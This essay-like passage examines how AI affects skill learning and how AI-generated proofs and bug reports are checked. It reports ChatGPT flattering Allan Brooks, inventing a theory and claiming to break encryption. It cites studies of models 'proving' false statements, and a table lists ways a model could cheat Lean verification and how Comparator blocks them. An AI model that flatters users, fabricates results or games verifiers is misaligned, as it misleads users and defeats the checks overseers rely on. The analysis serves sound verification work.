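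In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. A teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the students practised, and then they sat an exam without any help. One group practised with GPT Base, a chat program much like ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had instructions to give hints instead of answers. Teachers also gave it correct solutions and common mistakes. The third group practised with only their textbook and notes.

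Anthropic's trial, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), involved 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers. They had to write two short programs with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that they didn't know. Half had an AI assistant for this task, and then all of them took a quiz on Trio without AI.

| Group with AI | While using AI, compared with people without it | Afterwards, with nobody using AI |
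|---|---|---|
| Consultants doing the coding task | 86% of the data scientists' benchmark, 49 points higher | No better on coding questions |
| Students with GPT Base | Practice scores 48% higher | Exam scores 17% lower |
| Students with GPT Tutor | Practice scores 127% higher | Exam scores about the same |
| Programmers learning Trio | About two minutes faster, which could be chance | Average quiz score of 50%, compared with 67% |

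The relative loss was larger in the programming experiment than in the exam experiment. The GPT Base group's exam scores were 17% lower than the textbook group's, so if the textbook group had averaged 40 out of 100, the GPT Base group would have averaged about 33. The programmers' scores were 17 percentage points lower, which is a relative loss of 25%.

The least surprising result is that the consultants lost their added abilities when they no longer had AI. They had only a short time with each task, and few people learn to program from one exercise, with or without AI. The experiment shows that the consultants could do the work without learning how to do it themselves, but not that AI stopped them from learning.

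In the school experiment, students who practised without AI learned something that the GPT Base group missed. Many students with GPT Base just asked for the answers. GPT Tutor prevented this damage, but its students did no better in the exam than those with a textbook, even though they had more than doubled their practice scores. A large improvement while using AI can therefore leave no measurable improvement afterwards. Some of the improvement in practice also came from the teachers, who had put the correct solutions into the software.

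In the programmers' trial, the gap was widest on questions about debugging (finding out why a program doesn't work). Pipeline Mag also highlights this result. The programmers without AI had run into more errors with Trio and had to work out the causes themselves, which was probably useful practice.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a lot. Those who asked it to explain ideas, or questioned it about the code it had written, typically scored 65% or more. Those who handed over the coding or the debugging scored below 40%. But each group contained only a few people, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked questions might have learned more under any conditions.

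### What the removal test tells us

If a gain disappears when the AI is taken away, the ability behind it wasn't in the person. The consultants hadn't become programmers by using ChatGPT.

Some of the ability may still have come from the consultants, who had to explain the task, run the program and decide when it was finished. To measure their contribution, we would also need to know how ChatGPT did alone, as in the three-arm trials.

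If a gain persists without AI, the person has learned something. No group in the three experiments came out ahead after using AI, but these results don't establish a general rule, because the tests came soon after the work and the longest experiment covered only a few school topics. Someone who used GPT Tutor for a year might end up ahead of someone who had only a textbook, or further behind.

A group can also do worse than the comparison group without losing any skill. Suppose all the students would have scored 20 before practising, and the textbook group then reached 40 and the GPT Base group 33. The GPT Base group would still have improved by 13 points, though by less than the textbook group. To show that AI makes people lose skills they already have, researchers would have to test experienced people before and after a long period of using it.

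People are poor judges of how much they have learned. The students with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam. This is a reason to be careful with Anthropic's 2026 survey, in which 68% of users said they learned more with AI. The share was about the same among people who handed over whole tasks as among everyone else. Delegating may not harm learning, or people may not notice the harm. Anthropic accepts that its data don't rule out an erosion of skills.

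The effect on beginners could be the most serious, because they have the most to learn from doing the work. They now get fewer chances to do it at Anthropic, where the junior share of technical hires fell from 27% to 9% after early 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Nobody has shown that this leaves the company short of expertise, and it can hire people who learned elsewhere. If every company made the same change, there would eventually be fewer such people to hire.

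### Don't calculators fail the test too?

An engineer who has used a calculator for 20 years would do badly at long division without it, and a schoolchild who practises every week might beat her. We wouldn't conclude from this that she can't do engineering. Similarly, being unable to program without ChatGPT may not be a reason to think less of a consultant.

The objection is partly right. The ability to divide 8,051 by 83 quickly and accurately is in the calculator, and relying on it doesn't make the engineer any worse at engineering. When someone fails a removal test, we learn where the ability is, but not whether the person ought to have it. On the extended mind view, tools can be part of someone's thinking, so taking away the calculator may even be an unfair way to test her.

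Losing a skill to a tool matters more when the person still needs that skill to use the tool. An engineer with a calculator can forget long division, but she still has to decide what to divide by what, and to notice if the answer makes a bridge cable four kilometres thick. She could do both without the calculator. A test that takes the tool away should therefore measure the skills people need even when they have it. For a programmer whose AI writes the code, forgetting the exact commands is like forgetting long division, while being unable to read the code or find a fault in it is more like failing to notice the engineer's absurd answer. This is why the debugging result is the most worrying one in the programmers' trial.

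A calculator is also almost never wrong, so the engineer loses very little if he or she can't check its arithmetic. By Claude's own estimate, it did not succeed in about a third of the conversations in Anthropic's November sample.

The comparison with books is weaker still, because the school experiment tested it. Students in the third group practiced with their textbook and notes, then took the exam without them, just as the other groups took it without AI. They did better than the GPT Base group and as well as the GPT Tutor group. A textbook explains the method but leaves the student to work through the exercise, so the student learns some of the method.

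Whether it matters that a large gain disappears without the AI depends on why the person is doing the task. A school exercise is meant only to improve what the student can do afterwards, since the teacher already has the answer, so losing the gain is a failure. A consultant's client needs the data cleaned and may never care whether the consultant learned to program, so the same result may well be a success. It becomes a failure if the consultant later has to repair the program alone.

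The removal test also misses improvement in how well people use a model, because they can't show that skill without one. Measuring it requires comparing experienced and new users while both have the model. In *Learning curves*, Anthropic found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about five percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation. The difference was about three points among people doing the same kind of task. The experienced users may have learned from practice, but people who got poor results may also have stopped using Claude, which would leave the more successful ones in the sample.

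Price seems to have learned something like this over the months he spent giving Erdős problems to ChatGPT, but it wouldn't help him prove anything without the model.

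## How solutions are checked, what checking costs and who pays

Liam Price got his proof of problem 1196 in 80 minutes, but other people had to check it. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI gave mathematicians much more to check when it published 722 manuscripts with results on 372 open problems, all by an unreleased model. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

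How much work the recipients of a solution have left to do depends on the method of checking. The method that takes the least effort works for only a few of the results.

### Checking by calculation

Anyone with suitable software can confirm the Jacobian counterexample without knowing how Alpöge found it. Most results can't be checked this way. Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results, and some of those may need a long proof to confirm.

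Even where a calculation can check a solution, somebody has to write the program. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that such programs take a lot of work and often contain mistakes. In July 2026, two problems were removed from an earlier FrontierMath collection because their checking programs might have missed correct solutions. These programs also can't confirm that no solution exists, and the collection's own estimate is that 10–40% of its problems have no solution of the required form.

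Some calculations provide evidence that a solution is correct but don't prove it. HorizonMath, another collection of unsolved problems, accepts a proposed formula if its value agrees with a known number to many decimal places. That agreement doesn't prove the two are equal. For example, e^(π√163) differs from a whole number by less than a trillionth but isn't a whole number.

### What a Lean proof certifies

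If Lean's kernel accepts a proof and has no bugs, the statement in the code follows from Lean's basic axioms, whoever or whatever wrote the proof.

Checking a proof in Lean can save a lot of reading. One of the October manuscripts proves that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the primes are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The paper is 199 pages long, but Leech and colleagues note that the Lean statement is nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function. Someone who knows Lean can compare those nine lines with the claim and let the kernel check the proof.

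That person's confidence would still be second-hand. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that he believes claims verified in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority".

Lean can't detect a missing citation either, so human experts had to find the uncredited ideas that Scientific American reported in OpenAI's August results.

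### Ways to pass without proving the claim

A model can get Lean to accept its code without proving what it was supposed to prove. For example, it could redefine "prime" to mean "equal to 2" and then easily prove that every prime is even.

The organisation that develops Lean maintains a tool called Comparator to prevent this. The person who wants the proof supplies a trusted copy of the statement. Comparator compiles this copy and the submission separately, each in a sandbox (a closed-off part of the computer), and then compares them. Adamczewski and Bloom used it for *FrontierMath Erdős* and describe six ways to cheat that their setup blocks.

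| How a submission could cheat | What stops it |
|---|---|
| Alter its own copy of Lean, Mathlib or the problem | Only the Lean source leaves the model's workspace, and Comparator uses a clean copy of Lean |
| Include code that runs during compilation and changes the verdict | The sandbox limits what the code can write, and Comparator reaches its verdict outside the sandbox |
| Prove a theorem that only resembles the conjecture | The statement must be identical to the trusted copy |
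| Redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial | Every definition behind the statement must be identical too |
| Assume the result as an extra axiom, or leave a placeholder where the proof should be | Comparator allows only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Avoid the kernel, for example by switching it off | Comparator runs the whole proof through the kernel again |

People still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the sandbox. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains how the kernel failed in July 2026. Ramana Kumar had published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof only because of a bug in the kernel. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a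 short proof of a contradiction, and the developers had a fix within an hour of his report.

A week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel, also accepted the false disproof, because of an unrelated bug that nanoda's developers had already fixed. Passing both kernels therefore took two different bugs, and an up-to-date version of nanoda would have rejected the disproof. Lean (2026), a presentation about the language, names three kernels besides the official one, so a second check is easy to get.

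### Checking that it is the right statement

Comparator can't check whether the trusted statement means what mathematicians intended. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician behind the Xena blog, shows how easily a statement can go wrong using Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. His two-line Lean version looks right but is false, because it uses Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

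A mistake that makes a formal statement false would do little harm, because nobody could prove it. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. Suppose someone requires n to be at least 3 and accidentally also requires it to be less than 3. No number meets both conditions, so the statement is automatically true and Lean will accept a trivial proof of it.

The same reasoning helps when a statement is too long to check comfortably. The start-up Axiom Math recently formalised the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked the hardest ones carefully. He thinks the proof by Axiom's system is the best evidence that the statement is right. If a definition were wrong, the list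 would probably be missing a group, which would make the theorem false and impossible to prove.

Sometimes the Lean statement is accurate but isn't the advertised result. According to Buzzard, 290 of the October theorems come with Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. Comparator would accept the Lean proof if somebody supplied Corollary 5.4 as the trusted statement.

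OpenAI's papers of 4 December on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture have a similar gap. The conjecture is that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the sphere's smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. But the papers also claim that infinitely many counterexamples exist, which the Lean proof doesn't cover.

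Problems may be more common in the descriptions of Lean code than in the code itself. Buzzard's post lists four questions to ask about any Lean project: whether it states the right theorem, whether it compiles, which axioms it uses and whether a second kernel accepts it. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies these questions to the 26 Lean files behind the site's own pages. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the site overstated what the files proved.

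Even a correct Lean proof of the right statement doesn't show that the written proof is correct. The model may have repaired a mistake while translating the proof, or found a different argument. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, doesn't correspond to its Lean proof. The paper also proves that faithfully translating ambiguous mathematical text is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve.

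That theorem is about the worst possible texts, so it implies little about any particular paper. The mismatch between the two proofs doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether a result is true, but it matters to people who want to learn the argument or use it elsewhere, because they will be reading the version that Lean didn't check.

### The manuscripts that Lean didn't check

More than half of the October manuscripts came without Lean code. Buzzard estimates that around 45% included some, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that about a third of the results had formal proofs.

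On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had been formalised in Lean. Leech and colleagues report that another 14 manuscripts needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level.

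None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code, but this doesn't prove that manuscripts with Lean code are more reliable, because all three withdrawals came from a single error. If that error had been equally likely to appear in any manuscript, and had affected only papers of the same kind, it would still have had about a 55% chance of missing the ones with Lean code. The better reason to trust those manuscripts is that Lean's kernel would normally reject a proof containing a sign error.

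The withdrawals also show how errors spread when a model's papers build on each other. Another manuscript in the release proves that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof depends on two other new results from the release. If each of the three papers had an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be about 86%.

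*OpenAI Math Collection*, an index on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised to add more Lean proofs as it obtained them. It therefore published some results before doing the checking it had planned.

A month later, Buzzard wrote that many of the papers had not yet been checked against all four of his questions, though he had no reason to believe that they would fail.

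OpenAI had consulted a group of mathematicians hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Constantin reports that the advisers called the release "the beginning, not the completion" of the work. In guidelines published a week earlier, they had asked AI companies to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. They had also asked the companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models, because they feared this would let the companies get ahead of everyone else. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reports that OpenAI refused to stop this testing because it wants to keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics.

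### Reading by experts

Without a Lean proof, an expert has to read the argument. Asaf Karagila, a set theorist, had long offered a bottle of whisky for a solution to one of the problems in the release. The problem is whether the Partition Principle implies the Axiom of Choice, one of the standard axioms of set theory. In *OpenAI, the Partition Principle, and mathematics* (Karagila, 2026), he says that three people had asked him about OpenAI's answer before he got out of bed.

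Karagila can usually skim a set theory paper and get a good idea of what is going on. He took a brief look at this one and found it unclear, strangely structured and poorly referenced. He didn't look at the Lean code because he knows little about using Lean and the code was enormous. His complaints show that poor writing makes checking harder, even for one of the people best placed to do it, but they don't show that the result is wrong.

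Organised reviewing takes even more work. First Proof's second round had two or three referees for each of its 39 submissions, so testing four systems on ten problems took 78 to 117 reviews. Adamczewski and Bloom note that anyone testing another system has to repeat this work.

Experts also miss errors. Quanta Magazine reports that Axiom found 96 in 47 published papers while formalising the classification of finite simple groups. All were minor and correctable, so human review had worked reasonably well.

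### What each confirmed result costs

Suppose an attempt costs g to produce and c to check, and a fraction p of attempts are correct. It takes 1/p attempts on average to get a correct one, so if somebody checks every attempt, each confirmed result costs an average of (g + c)/p.

Illustration 1 is a hypothetical case of automatic checking. Each attempt costs $300 to produce, and a program checks it for almost nothing. If 6.5% of attempts are correct, which was the share of Aletheia's graded answers that solved the intended problem, each confirmed result costs $300/0.065, or about $4,600. The person running the model pays all of this, and nobody spends time checking the wrong answers.

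In Illustration 2, an expert takes ten hours to check each attempt, and the success rate is again 6.5%. Each confirmed result then takes about 154 hours of checking (10/0.065), 144 of them on wrong answers. At $100 an hour, the checking costs about $15,400, more than three times the $4,600 cost of running the model. If the experts work for free, the person running the model pays only the $4,600.

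Experts may need less than ten hours to reject a wrong answer with an obvious flaw. If they spent two hours on each wrong answer and ten on each correct one, each confirmed result would take about 39 hours of checking. But models often write wrong proofs that look convincing, and those take longer to reject.

Automatic checking also sometimes takes substantial computing resources. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and Buzzard's computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile it. He managed it only after Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

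For people who receive the answers, p is the share that is correct after the sender has removed the obvious failures. OpenAI published results on only about 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems it had tried, so the share of its published results that is correct may be well above 9%. But a high p doesn't help much when there is so much to read. About 400 of the October manuscripts had no Lean code. Even if every one were correct, checking them at ten hours each would take 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person.

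### Asking another model to check

A model that judged solutions well enough could greatly reduce the cost of checking. But solving problems and judging proofs are different skills. Gemini Deep Think won a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad but was only 50% accurate at grading Olympiad proofs.

In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could find the 24 errors that First Proof's expert referees had marked in 16 of the AI-written proofs from the second round.

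Two numbers describe how well a model finds errors. *Recall* is the share of the real errors that it finds, and *precision* is the share of its reported errors that are real. For example, if experts marked 24 errors and a model reports 30, including 18 of those 24, its recall is 75% and its precision is 60%. A model that objects to every line would have a recall of 100%, but its reports would be useless.

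Barkallah and colleagues found that models judged proofs better in parts than all at once. In their method, a model first rewrites the proof as a series of small parts, each with its own assumptions, conclusion and argument in ordinary language, and then checks each part separately. On the First Proof submissions, this found more of the errors than the usual method at every level of precision. Sixteen proofs are too few to measure the improvement well, and a model still makes every judgement, so passing this check is much weaker evidence that a proof is correct than passing Lean.

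A common way to catch more errors is to run the check several times and reject a proof if any run reports a fault, but this also rejects more correct proofs. If each run reports a fault in a correct proof 10% of the time, and the runs are independent, eight runs will reject 57% of correct proofs (1 − 0.9⁸).

When several models check a solution, they can disagree about whether it is correct. In *VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026), three models judged 12 attempts at an open problem about sending messages over unreliable channels, and an attempt passed only if all three approved it. Gemini approved three claimed solutions that GPT rejected, so the system would have announced a solution three times if Gemini had been the only judge. No expert decided which model was right, but Xu and colleagues still consider the problem open.

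The same system couldn't have recognised most correct proofs either. In 10 of the 12 cases, Claude returned an error or a reply that the software couldn't read, and the software counted this as a rejection. Someone who saw only the verdicts would have thought the models had checked and rejected all 12 attempts.

Model review is more useful for deciding what an expert should read first. Suppose 6.5% of proofs are correct, and a model passes 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. About 24% of the proofs that pass will be correct, so an expert who needs ten hours for each will spend about 42 hours per confirmed result instead of 154. But one correct proof in ten will never reach the expert.

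### Making the author do more of the work

The fairest way to reduce the burden of checking may be to have the person who submits a result supply a proof that others can check with little effort. Such proofs have become much easier to produce. Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, and Quanta Magazine reports that by November the company could do it in 30 hours. According to Taylor, any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can now verify their own papers in Lean.

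Some specialists worry about formalising mathematics too quickly. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support a large, coordinated effort but warn that a careless one would probably do lasting damage. Quanta Magazine mentions a Meta paper from May that claimed to formalise 26 textbooks but was full of errors. If authors submit Lean code that nobody has compared with their theorems, readers will have to check both the paper and the code.

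Theoretical computer scientists are trying a different approach for the 2027 edition of STOC, one of their main conferences. Its programme committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that people can now easily write papers on important problems that they don't understand. Under the experimental rules, each person may submit at most five papers. Every submission is public and carries its authors' names, and one of them must explain the work in a video. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

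The video works much like Tao's rule about being able to give a talk on the result, and making it takes little effort for an author who understands the paper. But it doesn't show that the proof is correct, and an author could read out a script that a model wrote. Publishing the names gives people a reason not to submit work they can't defend.

The limit of five papers doesn't seem to have kept submissions low. The conference's public list showed 1,665 in November, while the previous two editions had drawn about 800. There might have been even more without the limit, but 1,665 papers with three reviews each still require about 5,000 reviews.

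### When checking is a real burden

In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) call the October release "industrial pollution" of mathematics. They argue that people come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and reusing it, and that a flood of unreadable proofs uses up the attention this requires. They are right that attention is scarce, but they treat every manuscript as if someone had to read it in full, and a result with a nine-line Lean statement doesn't need that.

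It is fairer to compare the time spent on checking with the time needed to solve the problem without AI. If experts need 154 hours for each confirmed result, checking takes far longer than solving the First Proof topology problem, which took its contributor three or four hours, but probably far less time than solving the lattice problem, which took two mathematicians four or five months. If each check takes ten hours, attempts at a problem that would take an expert 500 hours to solve are worth checking even if only 2% of them are correct.

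This comparison assumes that somebody wants the answer. A correct solution to a problem that nobody cares about still takes ten hours to check.

Someone with a subscription can send out 100 more attempts at almost no extra cost. If each takes ten hours to check, experts would have to spend 1,000 hours on them. The sender has little reason to stop if the sender gets the credit for any success and the experts get nothing for finding the failures. This shifts the burden onto the experts, even if the results are worth more in total than the experts' time.

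Checking the proof of problem 1196 took little effort relative to the value of settling a conjecture that had been open for 60 years, and Barreto had looked at the proof before any expert had to. The October results with accurate Lean statements are also a clear gain, since most of the remaining work is to compare a statement with a theorem. But OpenAI published roughly 400 manuscripts without Lean code, leaving mathematicians to find the errors. It was already planning to formalise at least some of them, and it could have held them all back until it had formalised them. The workshops and conferences it has promised to fund may make up for some of the time mathematicians spend checking, but their stated purpose is to help people understand the major results, not to check the rest.

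## What happens when the user cannot judge the answer

Mathematicians who receive a manuscript without Lean code can still read it and look for errors, but Liam Price couldn't do that with his own proof. To someone in his position, a correct proof and a convincing wrong one look the same, because both use the same symbols and confident tone.

When a user cannot judge a proof, finding it convincing is almost no evidence that it succeeds. Suppose 6.5% of a model's proofs solve the problem, as with Aletheia's graded answers, and the user is convinced by 99% of those proofs and 95% of the rest. A proof that convinces him then has about a 6.8% chance of solving the problem, up from 6.5% before he read it.

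### Allan Brooks and his new mathematics

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Ontario, came to believe he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics. He spent 300 hours over 21 days discussing it with ChatGPT, according to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*.

Milton (2026) recounts in *Man vs. Machine* that Brooks began by asking ChatGPT what mathematicians are really finding when they find more digits of π. He then remarked that mathematics seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, which ChatGPT called "incredibly insightful". Brooks suggested that numbers might change over time, and within 36 messages ChatGPT was comparing him to the most advanced thinkers in physics and philosophy. It named the theory "chronoarithmics". It then claimed that the theory could help with the knapsack problem (choosing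 the most valuable items that fit in a bag), and later that it had broken modern encryption. ChatGPT guided Brooks through running programs he didn't understand.

Brooks had doubts from the first evening. He asked whether he sounded delusional, and ChatGPT answered, "Not even remotely crazy." He said he hadn't finished high school, and it replied that Leonardo da Vinci had no formal education either. A week later he asked whether it was stuck in some kind of role play, and it told him he was "deep in the woods of something real". He kept asking for three weeks, but he was asking the same chatbot that had made the claims he doubted.

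He looked for outside opinions too. Four friends were enthusiastic. He wrote to government agencies and cryptography experts. One expert sent him puzzles to crack, then stopped replying. Google's chatbot Gemini told him that if the theory worked, he would be a modern Einstein.

ChatGPT next claimed to have decoded a message from space, and Brooks contacted dozens of researchers about it. None of them answered. Their silence bothered him because he could judge it without any mathematics. He thought someone would surely reply to news of a message from aliens. On 24 May he opened a new chat with Gemini, described the discovery as a hypothetical case and asked how likely it was to be wrong. Gemini replied that the chance of it being real was "extremely low (approaching 0%)". Brooks passed the two chatbots' messages back and forth for half an hour, until ChatGPT admitted that it had made everything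 up.

Gemini's first answer went along with Brooks's excitement. Its second answer was right, but it relied mostly on how rarely such claims are true and doesn't seem to have come from examining the mathematics. If Price had described his proof of a 60-year-old conjecture in the same way, Gemini might well have told him that it was almost certainly wrong.

| | Price and problem 1196 | Brooks and chronoarithmics |
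|---|---|---|
| The claim | A precise conjecture that experts had posed | A theory that emerged during the conversation |
| Use of the model | One prompt, with no discussion | Hundreds of hours in which ChatGPT encouraged him |
| First outside opinion | A mathematics student who could alert experts | Friends who found the idea exciting |
| What settled it | Experts and Lean | A second chatbot, after a change of wording |

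Price also had a much newer model, so the difference in outcome doesn't come only from how the two men worked. But each had pages of confidently written mathematics that he couldn't check, so they were in nearly the same position when judging the answer for themselves.

Brooks told Michigan Public (2026) that he had suicidal thoughts after the truth came out and no earlier history of mental illness. The station also interviewed a man called James, who was trying to rescue his chatbot and recognised his own situation only when he read about Brooks in a newspaper.

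### Papers that nobody has read

Most people who send mathematicians unchecked AI proofs aren't in a crisis like Brooks's. Thomas Bloom told Quanta Magazine that many of them lack the background to verify the output and like to move fast. He said they ask their AI to check its own work, so the paper "grows and grows" to between 100 and 200 pages, and nobody will read it.

A longer paper has more places for a mistake, though it may seem more thorough to its author. If each page has a 1% chance of containing a fatal error, a five-page proof has a 95% chance of being sound, and a 150-page proof has a 22% chance.

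A user can avoid this without being a professor. Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service and almost completed a master's degree in mathematics, credits AI with most of the ideas in his recent papers. He works through each idea until he can simplify and generalise it. Before he relied on AI, he posted an argument on Bloom's site, and when Terence Tao replied that it had a flaw, van Doorn convinced him that it didn't. The people who produced the unread papers would have had to ask the chatbot to answer Tao's objection.

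### How often models "prove" false statements

ChatGPT's agreement with Brooks was an extreme example of *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to go along with whatever the user asserts. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, measured it by asking models to prove false statements. They took problems from 2025 mathematics competitions, had a model turn them into plausible but false statements, and had an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist review every one. For example, one problem asked for the difference between the largest and smallest possible areas of a hexagon. The altered version asked for a proof that the difference is 40, which is wrong.

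GPT-5 did best of the ten models, but it still "proved" 29% of the 504 false statements, while DeepSeek-V3.1 "proved" 70%. False proofs were more common on harder problems, where users most need help. On problems that required a proof, GPT-5 accepted the false version 21.5% of the time if it could solve the original, and 47.7% of the time if it couldn't.

Petrov and colleagues also edited conversations so that the false statement appeared to be the model's own suggestion. This raised the rate by up to about 16 percentage points. Brooks's conversation contained many such statements, because ChatGPT had invented much of the theory he kept asking it to confirm.

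*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) repeated the test with newer models and 87 false statements adapted from recent research papers.

| Model | Score on the 2026 USA Math Olympiad | False research statements it claimed to prove |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 62.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 83.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 95.5% |

GPT-5.4, which got a near-perfect score on the olympiad, claimed to prove most of the false statements. A model that is good at solving problems can therefore still falsely claim to have solved others. The rate of such claims more than halved between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it may be lower still for newer models.

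Price used a version of GPT-5.4, but he asked for a proof or a disproof, while the test asked only for a proof. He also took his conjectures from a list that experts had compiled. Theories that users bring themselves are much less likely to be true. If one in 100 is true, and a model "proves" every true one and 62% of the false ones, about 98% of its proofs will be of false claims.

A user can catch some errors without understanding the argument. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) examines invented citations and premises slipped in without justification. Anyone can look up whether a cited paper exists, but checking whether it contains the theorem takes more knowledge, and noticing a hidden premise takes much more. The study covered only eight proofs from a fairly weak model, so it can't show how common either error is.

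### How well people catch errors

Many people say they check what AI tells them. In a US survey of 1,503 people by Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, one common method was to compare the answer with other sources online. That works for a date or a dosage, but not for a new proof, because no other website contains it.

Nobody seems to have measured how often people without mathematical training notice that an AI's proof is wrong. Even on easier tasks, participants in the Oxford medical trial could hardly tell the model's good suggestions from its bad ones, and the novices in the computer-based biology study were badly overconfident.

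Experts also miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in AI ratings of teaching videos and asked experts to review the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. At those rates, if 20 of 100 ratings were wrong, the experts would catch about nine of them and reject eight correct ones. Of the 83 ratings they accepted, 11 would still be wrong, so their review would cut the error rate only from 20% to about 13%.

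Asking a model to explain its answer can make people worse at checking that answer. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) had people judge whether AI answers about a document were correct. Some had only the document, while others also got relevant passages from it or a model-written explanation. Both kinds of help made people faster, but those with explanations relied more on the answers and were worse at detecting wrong ones. Chatbots usually give this kind of explanation when users ask "Are you sure?"

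### Bug reports to curl

Software security offers a much larger set of cases, because thousands of people can use AI to look for flaws in the same program. One such program, curl, transfers data over the internet and runs on about 30 billion phones, cars, televisions and other systems. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, and a small team have to assess every report of a security flaw. By 2026 they were getting more than one report a day, Stenberg wrote in *The pressure*.

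In earlier years, more than 15% of the security reports sent to curl described real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, partly because people were submitting whatever a chatbot gave them in the hope of a reward. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a May 2025 report that included a demonstration and output from a debugging tool. The report attributed the vulnerability to a function that didn't exist in curl, and the debugging output was fake. Stenberg, who knows the program as well as anyone, wasted a lot of time on it. The sender could have found the mistake by searching the code for the function's name, which takes no expertise.

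A few months later, Joshua Rogers sent curl a list of more than 200 possible problems, also from an AI tool. Stenberg reported in *A new breed of analyzers* (2025) that the team made about 50 fixes based on the list. Rogers had 15 years of experience in cybersecurity, according to etn.se, so one might assume he had checked each finding before sending it.

Rogers's own account in *Retrospective* suggests that the tool did the filtering, since he mentions that Stenberg received the raw scan results, with about 20% false alarms. His main contribution came earlier, when he tested most of the products on the market on code with known flaws and chose the one that worked best. A user who can't check every answer can still find out how often a tool is right by testing it on problems with known answers.

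In spring 2026 the bad reports almost disappeared. Stenberg, in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), put the share of confirmed vulnerabilities back at 15–16%, although nearly every report now involved AI. Curl had stopped paying rewards at the end of January, which probably discouraged some careless reporters, though when asked online what the project had changed, Stenberg replied as bagder, "We changed nothing, the tooling changed." The number of reports then rose to about double the 2025 rate, so better tools are the more likely explanation for most of the improvement. Unlike in 2025, a good report often didn't need a user like Rogers.

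Reports also became easier to check. They now usually include a reproducer, a short program that triggers the flaw, which the maintainers can run without trusting the sender or the model. Stenberg noted in *ignore the slop* (2026) that making one takes "just a prompt or two".

The tools are still poor at judging how serious a flaw is. In November 2026 an automated service from Anthropic sent curl 45 findings that it classed as vulnerabilities. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), gives the team's verdict:

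- 5 were vulnerabilities.
- 36 were ordinary bugs.
- 3 weren't bugs.
- 1 was completely wrong.

So 91% of the findings pointed to a real problem, but only 11% were the vulnerabilities they were reported to be. The project had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, which accounts for some of the difference. The completely wrong finding included advice that would have created the weakness it described. A user who couldn't judge that finding, and saw that most of the others were real, might well have followed the advice.

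### What can stand in for the user's judgement

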